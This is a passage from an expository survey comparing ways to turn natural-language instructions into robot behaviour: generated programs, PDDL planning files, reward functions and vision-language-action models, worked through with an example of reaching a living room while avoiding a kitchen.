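This program finds the 8-step route, but it ignores failed moves, so it gets stuck at the locked door just as the fixed list does. To recover, it needs a branch for that case:

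```python
closed = []
route = find_route("living room", avoid=["kitchen"])
while not at("living room"):
    cell = route.pop(0)
    if not move_to(cell):
        closed.append(cell)
        route = find_route("living room", avoid=["kitchen"] + closed)
```

When the door doesn't open, the program adds it to the list of closed cells and finds the 11-step route back and along the top. The branch has to repeat the original constraint, because if the last line said only `avoid=closed`, the agent would turn round and walk through the kitchen, which takes 7 steps from the door. A careful reader could spot that mistake, but a test run with the door open would not reveal it.

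Liang and colleagues argue that such programs are easy to read, change and reuse, and that they let a robot follow new instructions without new training data. In a simulated tabletop test, they compared the programs with CLIPort, a neural policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar tasks that needed precise placement, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and the programs succeeded 89% of the time. When both the instructions and details such as object colours were new, CLIPort almost always failed, while the programs succeeded on 62% of the precise-placement tasks and 80% of the multi-step ones.

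Some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the functions. *CaP-X* (2026), a framework for testing agents that write robot code, notes that earlier systems often relied on high-level functions designed by humans. This makes it hard to tell how much the language model contributes. In the kitchen program, for example, `find_route` performs nearly all of the task.

Liang and colleagues also assume that every instruction is feasible. Before running a program, their system checks it for import statements and a few risky Python calls. These checks protect the computer but do not test whether the robot will do what the person asked.

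### Planning problems

With a planning problem, nobody has to write the recovery branch. PDDL, the standard input language of automated planners, splits such a problem into two files. The domain file describes the actions, with the conditions each one requires (its preconditions) and the changes it makes (its effects). The kitchen example needs only one action:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
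  :precondition (and (at ?from) (connected ?from ?to) (open ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (visited ?to) (not (at ?from))))
```

The question marks indicate variables. The agent can move from one cell to another if it is in the first, the two are connected and the second is open. The problem file then lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here it is with most of the map left out:

```
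(:objects start c1 c2 door kitchen living-room ...)
(:init (at start)
       (connected start c1) (connected c1 start) ...
       (open door) (open kitchen) (open living-room) ...)
(:goal (and (at living-room) (not (visited kitchen))))
```

The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, where each action's preconditions are true when it is taken. It returns the same 8 moves as before.

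The file includes `visited` facts because a goal in classical planning describes only the final state. Recording where the agent has been turns a constraint on the route into a condition on that state. The plan ends on arrival, so "avoid" here means "no kitchen until arrival", and the file doesn't restrict what the agent does afterwards.

When the agent finds the door locked, the system must delete `(open door)` from the problem file and enter the agent's current position. The planner then returns the 11-step route, and the unchanged goal still rules out the kitchen. Without this update, the planner will route the agent through the locked door again. If the top corridor is also closed, the planner can report that no plan exists.

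In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the problem file for a classical planner. A human expert supplied the domain file, and the prompt included one worked example. The approach is appealing because most classical planners are sound and complete, meaning that any plan they return is correct for the given files and that they will find a plan if one exists. GPT-4 with the planner solved 18 of 20 block-stacking problems, while GPT-4 planning alone solved 6. In a demonstration, a home robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can that was on the way. The planner had the robot deal with the can first, at a total cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan took the bottle to the pantry and then came back for the can, at a cost of 31.

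The guarantee applies to the files, not to whether they match the English instruction. Most of the failures Liu and colleagues saw came from mistakes in the problem file. In a floor-painting domain, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the planner found no solution. That kind of mistake is noticeable, but if the model dropped `(not (visited kitchen))` from the goal, the planner would return the 4-step route and correctly label it optimal for that file.

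The domain file also limits which goals the model can express. If the expert had written `move` without `visited`, GPT-4 could not have put the kitchen constraint in the goal. It could still have left out the connections to the kitchen, but then the planner's map would have been wrong.

### What systems use in 2026

Liang and colleagues used Codex and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but programs and planning problems are still in use. *RLE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents do robotics engineering, describes writing controller code as a main use of such agents in the field.

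Many current agents revise their programs after seeing the results. *CaP-X* found that several rounds of feedback, along with other extra computation, made agents substantially more robust even when they could call only low-level functions. Such an agent could notice the failed move at the door and write the missing branch. But a person who approved the original program would not have seen the new one, so being able to read the code beforehand is less useful.

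Other evaluations fix the program before testing. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a language model develops each program over 10 practice episodes, and the program then runs unchanged on the test episodes. When the robot first meets a locked door during testing, it recovers only if the model wrote the program to handle one.

Planning systems have also become agents. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes both the PDDL domain file and the problem file, without an expert's domain file. The agent can call a syntax checker and a planner, and it repairs the files for up to 50 rounds. It can also use a second model to compare the plan with the English description. The second model is not given the PDDL, so it can catch a plan that is valid for the files but physically impossible, such as one that moves a ring from underneath another. The system produced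 workable plans for 90% of its test problems.

Long problem files are another difficulty. Even the small map above needs 40 `connected` facts, two for each pair of neighbouring cells. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about 10,000 blocks that takes tens of thousands of lines of PDDL to express. The paper calls a model that writes PDDL for a separate planner a formalizer. In its method, the formalizer writes a short Python program that generates the problem file, so a loop can fill in the repetitive facts.

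The skills that plans use are also changing. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes agents that call vision-language-action models as tools. These neural networks take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. A step in the plan may then be another English sentence, such as "open the door", which is easy to read but leaves the movements to a trained network, so a person checking the plan can no longer assume that each step is a skill with known behaviour.

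## The case for turning instructions into reward functions

A plan fixes what the robot does and in what order, even if its steps are English sentences. A reward function instead scores what happens, and a planner or learning algorithm looks for the behaviour with the highest total score.

MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues argue for rewards in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015) by criticising translation into robot command languages. Those languages express a sequence of actions that often suits only one situation. A reward specifies the goal and leaves the planner to choose the actions, so the same command can work in a new building or on a robot with different actions. If a wheeled robot that can only turn and drive forward replaces the agent on the loop map, the list of moves north, east and south no longer works, but a reward of 1 for entering the living room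 still describes where the robot should end up.

### Rewards with blanks to fill in

MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, set out the model in detail. A designer first writes a few "lifted tasks", which are reward functions with variables in place of particular objects. The one for carrying things is

R(s, a, s′) = 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r) is true in s′, and 0 otherwise

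where s′ is the state after the action, ?o can be any movable object and ?r any room. "Take the yellow chair to the red room" selects this task and adds two conditions, isYellow(?o) and isRed(?r). The system finds objects in the current building that meet the conditions, fills in the blanks and passes the finished reward to an ordinary MDP planner.

The machine-translation model mentioned earlier is IBM Model 2, a statistical method from the early 1990s, which here learns which English words tend to go with which symbols. In *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014), the agent learns the meanings of words from demonstrations, so nobody has to label each sentence with the right reward. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. If a demonstrator hears a command and pushes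 a chair into the red room, tasks that end with the chair in the red room become more probable.

The blanks make transfer possible. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* and the model above share a simulated world of coloured rooms, and *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* uses it to show why. If training ties "the blue room" to the identifier room1, and someone then swaps the blue and green rooms, every command about the blue room fails. A reward that refers to roomIsBlue still works after the swap. The same paper states that transfer to another robot works if both robots represent tasks in the same way. The new robot can have different wheels or arms, but it must be able to tell whether a block is in a room.

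MacGlashan and colleagues report in the 2015 paper that their learned model carried over to new environments and to a robot whose actions differed from those in training. The notes with the accompanying code, jmacglashan's *commandsToTasks*, give an accuracy of about 85%, but this was measured on the training commands, so it is little guide to accuracy on new ones. In a very small test of the reward-and-punishment version, one of the researchers taught an agent seven commands. The agent understood all three commands about moving objects before receiving any correction. However, the rooms used for those three commands each contained only one movable object, so the agent only had to recognise the type of task and the colour of the destination.

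Leaving the means to the planner also takes computing time. People mix broad commands such as "grab a pallet" with fine ones such as "tilt back a little bit", and a planner that works out every small movement for a broad command can be slow. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* describes a network that chooses a level of detail together with the reward, so the planner can take large steps when the command is broad. With this network, the robot responded within a second on 90% of tasks, while the baselines took more than twenty seconds on half of them.

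### Parsing a sentence into a goal condition

A fixed list of lifted tasks cannot cover "go to the room that the block is in", where one description sits inside another. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, build the reward out of smaller parts instead. They use lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions and applying them to one another. In a scene with a red chair, "go to the chair" becomes

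near(the(λx.agent(x)), the(λy.red(y) ∧ chair(y)))

The part beginning λy is a function that returns true for anything that is both red and a chair. "The" picks out the object for which this function returns true, and "near" checks whether the agent is next to that object. The agent gets a reward of 1 in states where the whole expression is true and 0 elsewhere.

The parser learns from sentences paired with pictures of the world before and after the task. It accepts a candidate expression if it is false before the task and true after, a check that needs no planning. On a set of 50 training commands, learning took 87 seconds. A version that ran a planner on each candidate, looking ten steps ahead, took more than six hours and was slightly less accurate.

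For the main test, online workers wrote 2,211 commands for 23 tasks, and the researchers removed 174 that were vague or wrong. The parser reached an F1 score of 0.82 on the cleaned data, where F1 combines the share of outputs that are right with the share of commands handled correctly. The score was 0.64 with the bad commands left in. It was 0.71 when each training sentence came with one before-and-after pair instead of three, because a single pair fits too many meanings. For example, if the robot moves next to a block in the blue room, the pair also fits "be in the blue room".

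Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their goal states cannot express instructions such as "walk carefully along the river", and the kitchen instruction would lose its second clause for the same reason. They also saw a milder form of the problem on a real robot. When told to "get to the right of the block", the robot was supposed to drive round it. Instead, it pushed the block until it was on the block's right, because that plan scored better and nothing in the reward required the block to stay still.

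Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues list this work among translations into LTL, although Williams and colleagues mention LTL only as a possible extension. The mistake is understandable, because the lambda expression, like agentInRoom(roomIsRed), is both a reward and a formal sentence that a person can read before the robot moves.

### Learning the reward as a neural network

Both of these methods need someone to program predicates such as "near" and "in", but the reward network of Fu and colleagues does not. It receives the command and four small images of the agent's surroundings, with every pixel already labelled by object type. Their argument resembles MacGlashan's. For "go to the fruit bowl", a good reward could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, while a policy needs a different route in every house. A network that maps the command straight to actions has to learn both what the words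 mean and how to get around, and it fails if either part fails.

They train the network by inverse reinforcement learning, on the assumption that a demonstrator is exponentially more likely to follow trajectories with higher total reward. The update to the network's parameters θ is

Σ (ρ_D(s, a) − ρ\*(s, a)) ∇r_θ(s, a), summing over states and actions

where ρ_D is how often the demonstrations take action a in state s, and ρ\* is how often the best policy for the current reward would do so. The update raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than that policy, and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often. If the demonstrations follow the detour while the current reward favours the short route, the update lowers the reward for being in the kitchen. Demonstrations can therefore teach a constraint on the route, which before-and-after pictures cannot. Whether the network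 would connect the lower reward with the words "avoid the kitchen" is another matter, because all of Fu's commands had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y".

The researchers tested the method in simulated houses, including some that did not appear in training. They compared it with a policy trained to copy the best possible actions.

| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
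| Copied policy | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Learned reward, exact planner | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Learned reward, reinforcement learning with hints | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Learned reward, reinforcement learning alone | 7.7% | 8.0% |

The first two rows support the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, but the comparison is uneven because the exact planner had a complete model of each new house, while the copied policy had to act in a house it had never seen. When the agent had to learn its way around by trial and error, the learned reward did no better than the copied policy. The "hints" in the third row were extra rewards for moving in a useful direction, and calculating them also required a model of the house.

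Exploration was part of the difficulty. Fu and colleagues trained a second network directly on the true rewards, and it also reached only 9.2% in new houses without hints. With hints it reached 57.5%, compared with 14.9% for the reward learned from demonstrations, so errors in the learned reward mattered too. One common error was rewarding the agent for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down.

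*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduces AGILE, a method that needs even less from the demonstrator. It learns from examples of goal states, such as pictures of red blocks arranged in an L. AGILE trains a policy together with a reward model, which learns to tell the expert's goal states from states the policy has reached. The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever the reward model assigns its current state a probability above 0.5 of being a goal state.

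As the policy improves, more of the states it reaches are goal states, but this arrangement still trains the reward model to treat them as failures. The researchers therefore discarded the states that the reward model rated most likely to be goals before each update. In the best setting, they discarded the top 75% and used only the rest as examples of failure.

The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time at arranging coloured shapes on a grid, following instructions such as to put a red circle directly north of a blue square. It did just as well on instructions held out of training. On the harder task of building shapes from blocks, it succeeded in 58% of episodes overall. Its success rate was 92% when four blocks were present and 24% when four more of another colour were in the way. These were simple worlds with small artificial languages, and the best results on the first task took more than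 100,000 example goal states.

The most relevant experiment tested whether what an instruction asks for can be separated from how to achieve it. After training, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable. Success on instructions mentioning a red square fell from 98% to 52%, because the policy kept trying to move them. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train the policy further. Success rose to 69.3% without any new examples from an expert, so the reward model was still useful for judging success after the physics had changed. The recovery was only partial, even though nearly all of the instructions could still be carried out.

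AGILE's examples also show only goal states, so an agent could not learn from them to stay out of the kitchen on its way to the goal.

### Having a language model write the reward

Learned rewards need many examples for each new kind of task, but a language model trained on large amounts of English and code can write a reward function with few or none. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, argue that rewards suit such models better than motor commands do. People ask a robot to stand up without mentioning the torque at its hip, and the models' training text contains little about torques.

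Their system has three stages. A first language model, the Motion Descriptor, describes the requested movement by filling in a template with blanks for details such as body height and the position of each foot. A second model, the Reward Coder, turns the description into code that sets the terms of a reward function. A program called MuJoCo MPC then searches for movements with a high reward. It plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and plans again from wherever the robot ends up.

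The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ. For example, rᵢ for body height h is h − ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns this difference into a number that is never negative, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the term matters. The language model chooses the targets and weights, while the researchers wrote the list of available terms.

Yu and colleagues tested their system on nine tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, such as rolling over and standing on two feet, and eight for a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand, such as opening a drawer. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 10 reward functions, and the researchers ran each one 50 times. The system reliably completed 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, the program-writing method from the previous section.

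Both methods used GPT-4, so the gap comes mainly from what the model could control. The Code as Policies programs could turn the four-legged robot towards a heading, make it walk, or set its joint angles directly. For the arm, they could move the palm to a point and open or close the hand. They did well where these skills fitted the task, as with touching an object, but failed on movements that nobody had supplied a skill for, which an optimiser can invent. A better library of skills would probably have narrowed the gap, and the reward method also depended on hand-written parts.

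The Motion Descriptor also mattered. Without it, the reward for opening a drawer often had a term for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle, so the optimiser received no reward for this necessary first step.

None of the 17 instructions asked the robot to avoid anything, which would have been a harder test. In the kitchen example, suppose the reward is minus the straight-line distance to the living room, with a penalty for each step in the kitchen, and the optimiser plans three steps ahead. The agent never takes the detour, because going north increases the distance at each of those steps. It walks through the kitchen if the penalty is small and gets stuck in the cell beside the kitchen if the penalty is large. Yu and colleagues also note that their design does not support rewards that change over time, which rules out "go to the office and then the living room"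 as a single reward. A reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards according to what has happened so far, can provide the memory this instruction needs.

### How large should the penalty be?

Even with a planner that looks far enough ahead, somebody has to choose the weights. A language model might write this reward for the kitchen instruction:

```python
def reward(state):
    r = 0.0
    if in_room(state, "living room"):
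        r += 1.0      # the run ends here
    if in_room(state, "kitchen"):
        r -= c
    return r
```

The sentence gives no value for c. On the original loop, with a discount factor of 0.95, the short route earns 0.95³ − 0.95c and the detour earns 0.95¹¹. The agent stays out of the kitchen only if

c > 0.95² − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the threshold was 0.46. A penalty of 0.4 therefore lets the agent in under that discount factor but keeps it out under the new one, although the building and the instruction are the same. The discount factor is usually part of the learning algorithm, and a model that writes only the reward may not have access to its value.

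The map with the door is even more awkward. The returns below use c = 0.2 and the same discount of 0.95, and they count from the moment the agent chooses its route.

| Situation | Best return avoiding the kitchen | Best return through the kitchen | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At S, door open | 0.70 | 0.67 | Uses the door |
| At S, knows the door is locked | 0.57 | 0.67 | Crosses the kitchen |
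| Beside the door, finds it locked | 0.60 | 0.57 | Goes round the top |

The agent obeys the instruction in the first and third situations and breaks it in the second. In the third, it has already walked away from the kitchen, so the shortcut saves four steps instead of eight.

A supporter of rewards can fairly reply that 0.2 is a bad choice of c for a map on which every move succeeds. With c = 1, the agent stays out of the kitchen in all three situations, however long the detour. If someone blocked every other route, it would stay where it was, because the penalty for crossing the kitchen would exceed the value of arriving. But once the robot can slip, a larger penalty can also make it avoid useful routes that only pass near the kitchen, and Littman and colleagues' counterexample shows that sometimes no penalty works.

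### Correcting the reward after watching the agent

Engineers also have trouble designing good rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not the best possible. Eureka automates the trial and error. It gives GPT-4 the task description and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and asks for 16 candidate rewards. It trains an agent on each one and scores the agents. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate and a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, or 400 training runs per task.

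Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten types of robot. The experts' rewards were the benchmarks' official ones, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them, so the tuning did not favour Eureka. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen using Eureka and a series of progressively harder exercises.

But Eureka needs a fitness function, a program that scores how well a trained agent did the task. These benchmarks came with one, but someone who gives a robot a new instruction usually doesn't have one, and writing it means solving much of the original problem. If the fitness function for the kitchen instruction counts only arrivals in the living room, a reward with c = 0 scores as well as one with c = 1, so the search does not favor keeping the penalty. Using a stronger language model would not remove the need for a fitness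 function.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fitness function with a person. GPT-4 writes the reward from the instruction and a short Python description of the robot and objects. The reward is dense, meaning it gives credit for steps towards the goal, such as moving the gripper nearer to a cube. This helps because a learner rewarded only once one cube sits on another may never succeed by chance. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on these rewards matched or beat agents trained on rewards written by experts.

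After training, a user watches a video of the agent and comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 revises the reward. An instruction for a simulated four-legged "ant" to lie down did not specify which way up it should be, and a comment that the torso should face the other way was enough to correct it. On a cube-stacking task, comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% in fewer than three rounds when the first attempt was reasonably good, but helped less when it was poor. The researchers supplied the comments themselves, though they looked only at videos and learning curves, not the code.

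Like a test run of the recovery program with the door open, a video can fail to reveal an error. With c = 0.2, the agent goes through the door, so the user sees nothing to correct. Someone who reads the code can at least see the value of c and ask whether it is large enough.

### Vision-language models as judges

Reward code also relies on variables such as the position of a cube. A simulator supplies these exactly, but a real robot has to estimate them. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to a real arm, they added an object detector, a depth camera and a printed marker to locate the table.

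Many newer systems avoid this by using a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to score the robot's behaviour against the instruction. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses such models to produce rewards while the robot is learning. The approach has become common enough for a survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), on rewards that measure how far a robot has got with its task. Progress towards the living room is a poor measure for the kitchen instruction unless the score also accounts for the route, because an agent crossing the kitchen gets closer with every step, while an agent taking the detour first moves away.

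Lee and Wagenmaker (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well vision-language models judge real robots. They built a benchmark from large collections of robot recordings and found that no model, open or proprietary, did well across all the tasks. They then trained two models on the same kind of data. A real robot trained with rewards from the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, performed better than one trained with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, but not as well as one trained with rewards from a human.

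With these judges, people don't have to write predicates, detectors or reward code, but they lose the readable expression. There is no c to look up, so a person can check the reward only by trying it on examples. An agent that trains against the judge may also find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons. The judge's reading of the instruction can also be unstable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines "paraphrase fragility", in which rewording an instruction changes the reward for an identical trajectory. "Go to the living room but avoid the kitchen" and "keep out of the kitchen on your way to the living room" should lead to the same penalty. If a judge penalises the short route through the kitchen under only one of them, the agent's route will depend on which sentence the person used.

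## The case for training a policy on instructions directly

When a vision-language model scores a robot's behaviour, the robot still has to learn from those scores. A more direct method is to train a single network on recordings of robots carrying out instructions. The trained network converts an instruction into motor commands with no formula, plan or reward in between. Most current networks of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), like those that some planning agents call as tools.

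Supporters like that nobody has to design a vocabulary. Robot Control Language had no names for particular rooms, and the reward parsers needed someone to program predicates such as "near". A VLA accepts any sentence. On its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind advertises that people can command and redirect its newest VLA in everyday language. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence on requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", which it handled much better than the company's earlier models did. A formal language would need a predicate for things people eat soup with, and a designer probably wouldn't think of that in advance.

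The same argument applies to words that people understand but can't define. Which room is "the messy one" depends on how the rooms look, and "gently" depends on how the robot moves. A developer can record people guiding the robot gently and label the recordings with that word, instead of choosing a maximum force. So far the evidence is better for descriptions of objects than for instructions about manner. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that instructions about manner did not reliably help five publicly available models.

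Supporters also expect performance to keep growing with data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, cites one model, LingBot-VLA, that improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The variety of the data matters too. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their data, the model did worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a single routine for problems as different as an inside-out garment and an ingredient that falls off a scoop: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next.

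This argument concerns large datasets, and supporters of compositional grounding dispute it for small ones. For example, CLIPort's failures on new instructions came from a policy trained on a simulated tabletop, so they are weak evidence of how a model trained on thousands of hours of data from several kinds of robot would perform.

### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, so it doesn't have to learn what a kitchen looks like from robot data. It converts the camera images and the instruction into vectors and combines them, which lets the vectors for "kitchen" affect how the network uses the part of the image that shows a kitchen.

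An action decoder then turns the combined vectors into motor commands. In π0.7, the vision-language model has about 4 billion parameters and the decoder, called an action expert, has 860 million. The decoder outputs a chunk of 50 actions, which covers one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer chunk.

The simplest decoder divides each direction of movement into numbered bins and outputs the bin numbers as if they were words. π0.7 instead uses flow matching. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a plausible chunk of actions. This helps when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them leave S going east and half going north, flow matching can produce either movement, while a network trained to output the average movement will head diagonally into a wall.

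Attaching an untrained decoder can also damage what the vision-language model has already learned about words and pictures. Ai and colleagues therefore stop the decoder's training signal from reaching that model and instead train the model on a separate, coded version of the same actions.

### What the training objective rewards

Training looks for the network parameters θ that maximise

E[log π_θ(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_{t−T}, …, o_t, C_t)]

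The a's are the actions that the demonstrator took next, the o's are recent camera images and joint positions, and C_t is the context, which includes the instruction. E is an average over the training data. The objective is higher when the policy gives more probability to what the demonstrator did. (A flow-matching decoder maximises an approximation to this quantity.)

Whether this favors a policy that uses the text depends on the data. Suppose half the demonstrations on the original loop are labeled "go to the living room" and take the 4-step route, while the other half are labeled "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen" and take the detour. At S, a policy that ignores the text does best by giving east and north a probability of 0.5 each, for an average log-probability of −0.69. A policy that uses the text can reach 0, the maximum.

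After that first step, the instruction adds no information, because the agent's position already shows which way the demonstrator went. Averaged over the 16 steps of the two routes, the gain from using the instruction is about 0.09 per step. In general, a policy can gain at most the conditional mutual information I(A; L | O), which measures how much the instruction L reveals about the demonstrator's action A once the observation O is known.

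If every demonstration from S takes the detour, that quantity is zero. A policy that ignores the sentence then scores as well as one that follows it, and might go north even when someone sends it to the kitchen. Ai and colleagues describe the same problem in real data, where a model will often ignore language in a given scene if the robot always does the same thing there in the training data.

Even when the words help, the policy may learn the wrong meaning. In the half-and-half data above, "avoid the kitchen" could just as well mean "go north". Only demonstrations in buildings with the kitchen somewhere else would distinguish the two meanings. The objective also contains no penalty for breaking an instruction. If the demonstrator goes north, giving 5% probability to a step towards the kitchen raises the loss by the same amount as giving 5% to a harmless bump against the wall. And unless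 the data include several wordings of an instruction, nothing in the objective requires them to produce the same behaviour. This fits the finding in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) that rewording instructions lowered success in several VLAs.

Park and colleagues suspect that the usual way of labelling data makes this worse. Standard datasets attach one sentence to a whole recording, even though the robot approaches an object, grasps it and carries it in that time. A model can then treat the sentence as little more than a label for the task. Park and colleagues distinguish instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as which path to take. In the kitchen example, the living room is the "what" and avoiding the kitchen is the "how", which such labels teach least well.

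### From RT-2 to the models of 2026

Google's RT-2 was the first model to be called a VLA. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls its announcement robotics' "GPT-3 moment", after the first language model to handle a wide variety of tasks without special training for each. The table draws on Kadam and Parsa's account of what followed and on the π0.7 paper. In the table, an episode is one recorded run of a robot.

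| Model | Released | Robot training data | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | July 2023 | About 130,000 episodes | Actions written as text tokens, with web data mixed into the training |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 970,000 episodes from many robots | An open model that anyone can adapt |
| π0 | October 2024 | About 10,000 hours | A flow-matching decoder for fast, precise movement |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | About 100 homes, plus other robots | Long cleaning tasks in homes it had never seen |
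| π0.7 | April 2026 | Demonstrations, failed attempts and earlier models' runs | Prompts that also describe speed, quality and the next desired scene |

Larger models were not the main source of progress. The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and produced one to three actions per second. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed a later 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2. π0, with 3.3 billion, could control a robot at up to 50 actions per second.

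According to its developers, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, it folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which the developers had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert human operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time. Ai and colleagues caution that with so much training data, they can't always tell whether a task is really new.

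Google DeepMind's models have also progressed quickly. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the model, released in July, can control an entire humanoid, which walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a green bin on a bottom shelf. DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. According to company figures in a Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

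A humanoid using the new model also sorted metal brackets with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. But 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not say how many attempts that covers, and that a second model kept track of the overall job. Sorting brackets in a set order also tests dexterity more than language understanding.

Direct policies have not displaced the alternatives. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report by entrants in a household-robot competition, describes a policy built on π0.5, which is still a common starting point more than a year after its release. The team gave 14 of the 100 tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because that agent could solve some tasks that the policy could not.

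### Subtasks in plain words

An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" covers minutes of work, so many systems split the policy in two. Kadam and Parsa write the split roughly as

π(A | o) = π_low(A | I, q, z) · π_high(z | I, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the instruction, I the camera images, q the robot's joint positions and A the chunk of actions. The high-level policy outputs z, often a short sentence such as "open the fridge door", and the low-level policy turns it into movement. Hi Robot uses a separate model for each policy, while π0.5 uses a single network that outputs the subtask and then the actions. DeepMind's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps, coordinates with the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress.

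A person can also supply the subtasks. Ai and colleagues used instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer" to coach π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task missing from its robot data. They then trained a high-level policy on the coaching sentences, without recording any new movements. This policy guided the robot about as well as the human coach had.

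For the kitchen instruction, the high-level policy might output "go north to the corner", "go east to the next corner" and "go south to the living room". Someone reading these sentences could see whether the robot was taking the long way round and interrupt if it wasn't.

These subtasks meet only half of the first section's test for an intermediate representation, because they come between the instruction and the behaviour and people can read them, but they have no fixed meaning. The definitions of "eventually" and "always" determine which label sequences satisfy ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen, whichever robot is moving. No such definition exists for "follow the corridor", which at S could mean going north or east. It means whatever the low-level policy does after receiving it, and that can change with the camera image or the next round of training. A program therefore can't prove that a list of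 subtasks satisfies the original instruction.

Information can also be lost between the two levels, because the low-level policy in the equation receives z but not ℓ. If the high-level policy writes only "go to the living room", the low-level policy never receives the ban on the kitchen. π0.7 reduces this risk by giving the low-level policy both the original task and the current subtask.

A policy that takes instructions in plain words may also have a limited vocabulary. Park and colleagues point out that in many of these systems, the low-level policy can carry out only the kinds of command it was trained on. The air-fryer coaching suggests that π0.7 is less restricted. Yet its developers also designed a small vocabulary for controlling how well and how fast the robot works, using fixed-format fields that include a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a true-or-false entry for mistakes.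 With these labels, the model kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality laundry recordings, whereas without them more data could make it worse.

### No separate goal to check

When a policy is trained directly on instructions, the goal is written down only in the person's own sentence, ambiguities included. The policy's parameters affect whether the robot enters the kitchen after reaching the living room, but nobody can look up which reading of "avoid" the policy learned.

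Changing the goal is harder for the same reason. An engineer can replace one temporal-logic formula with another, or raise the penalty c in a reward function. With a VLA, the engineer must either reword the instruction and hope the behaviour changes as intended, or collect more demonstrations and retrain.

A program also can't verify the goal before the robot moves. When no acceptable route exists, an LTL planner would report this, but a VLA keeps producing actions. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether the company's reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help. That ability would be useful, but a learned prediction can be wrong in ways that an exhaustive search of a correct map can't.

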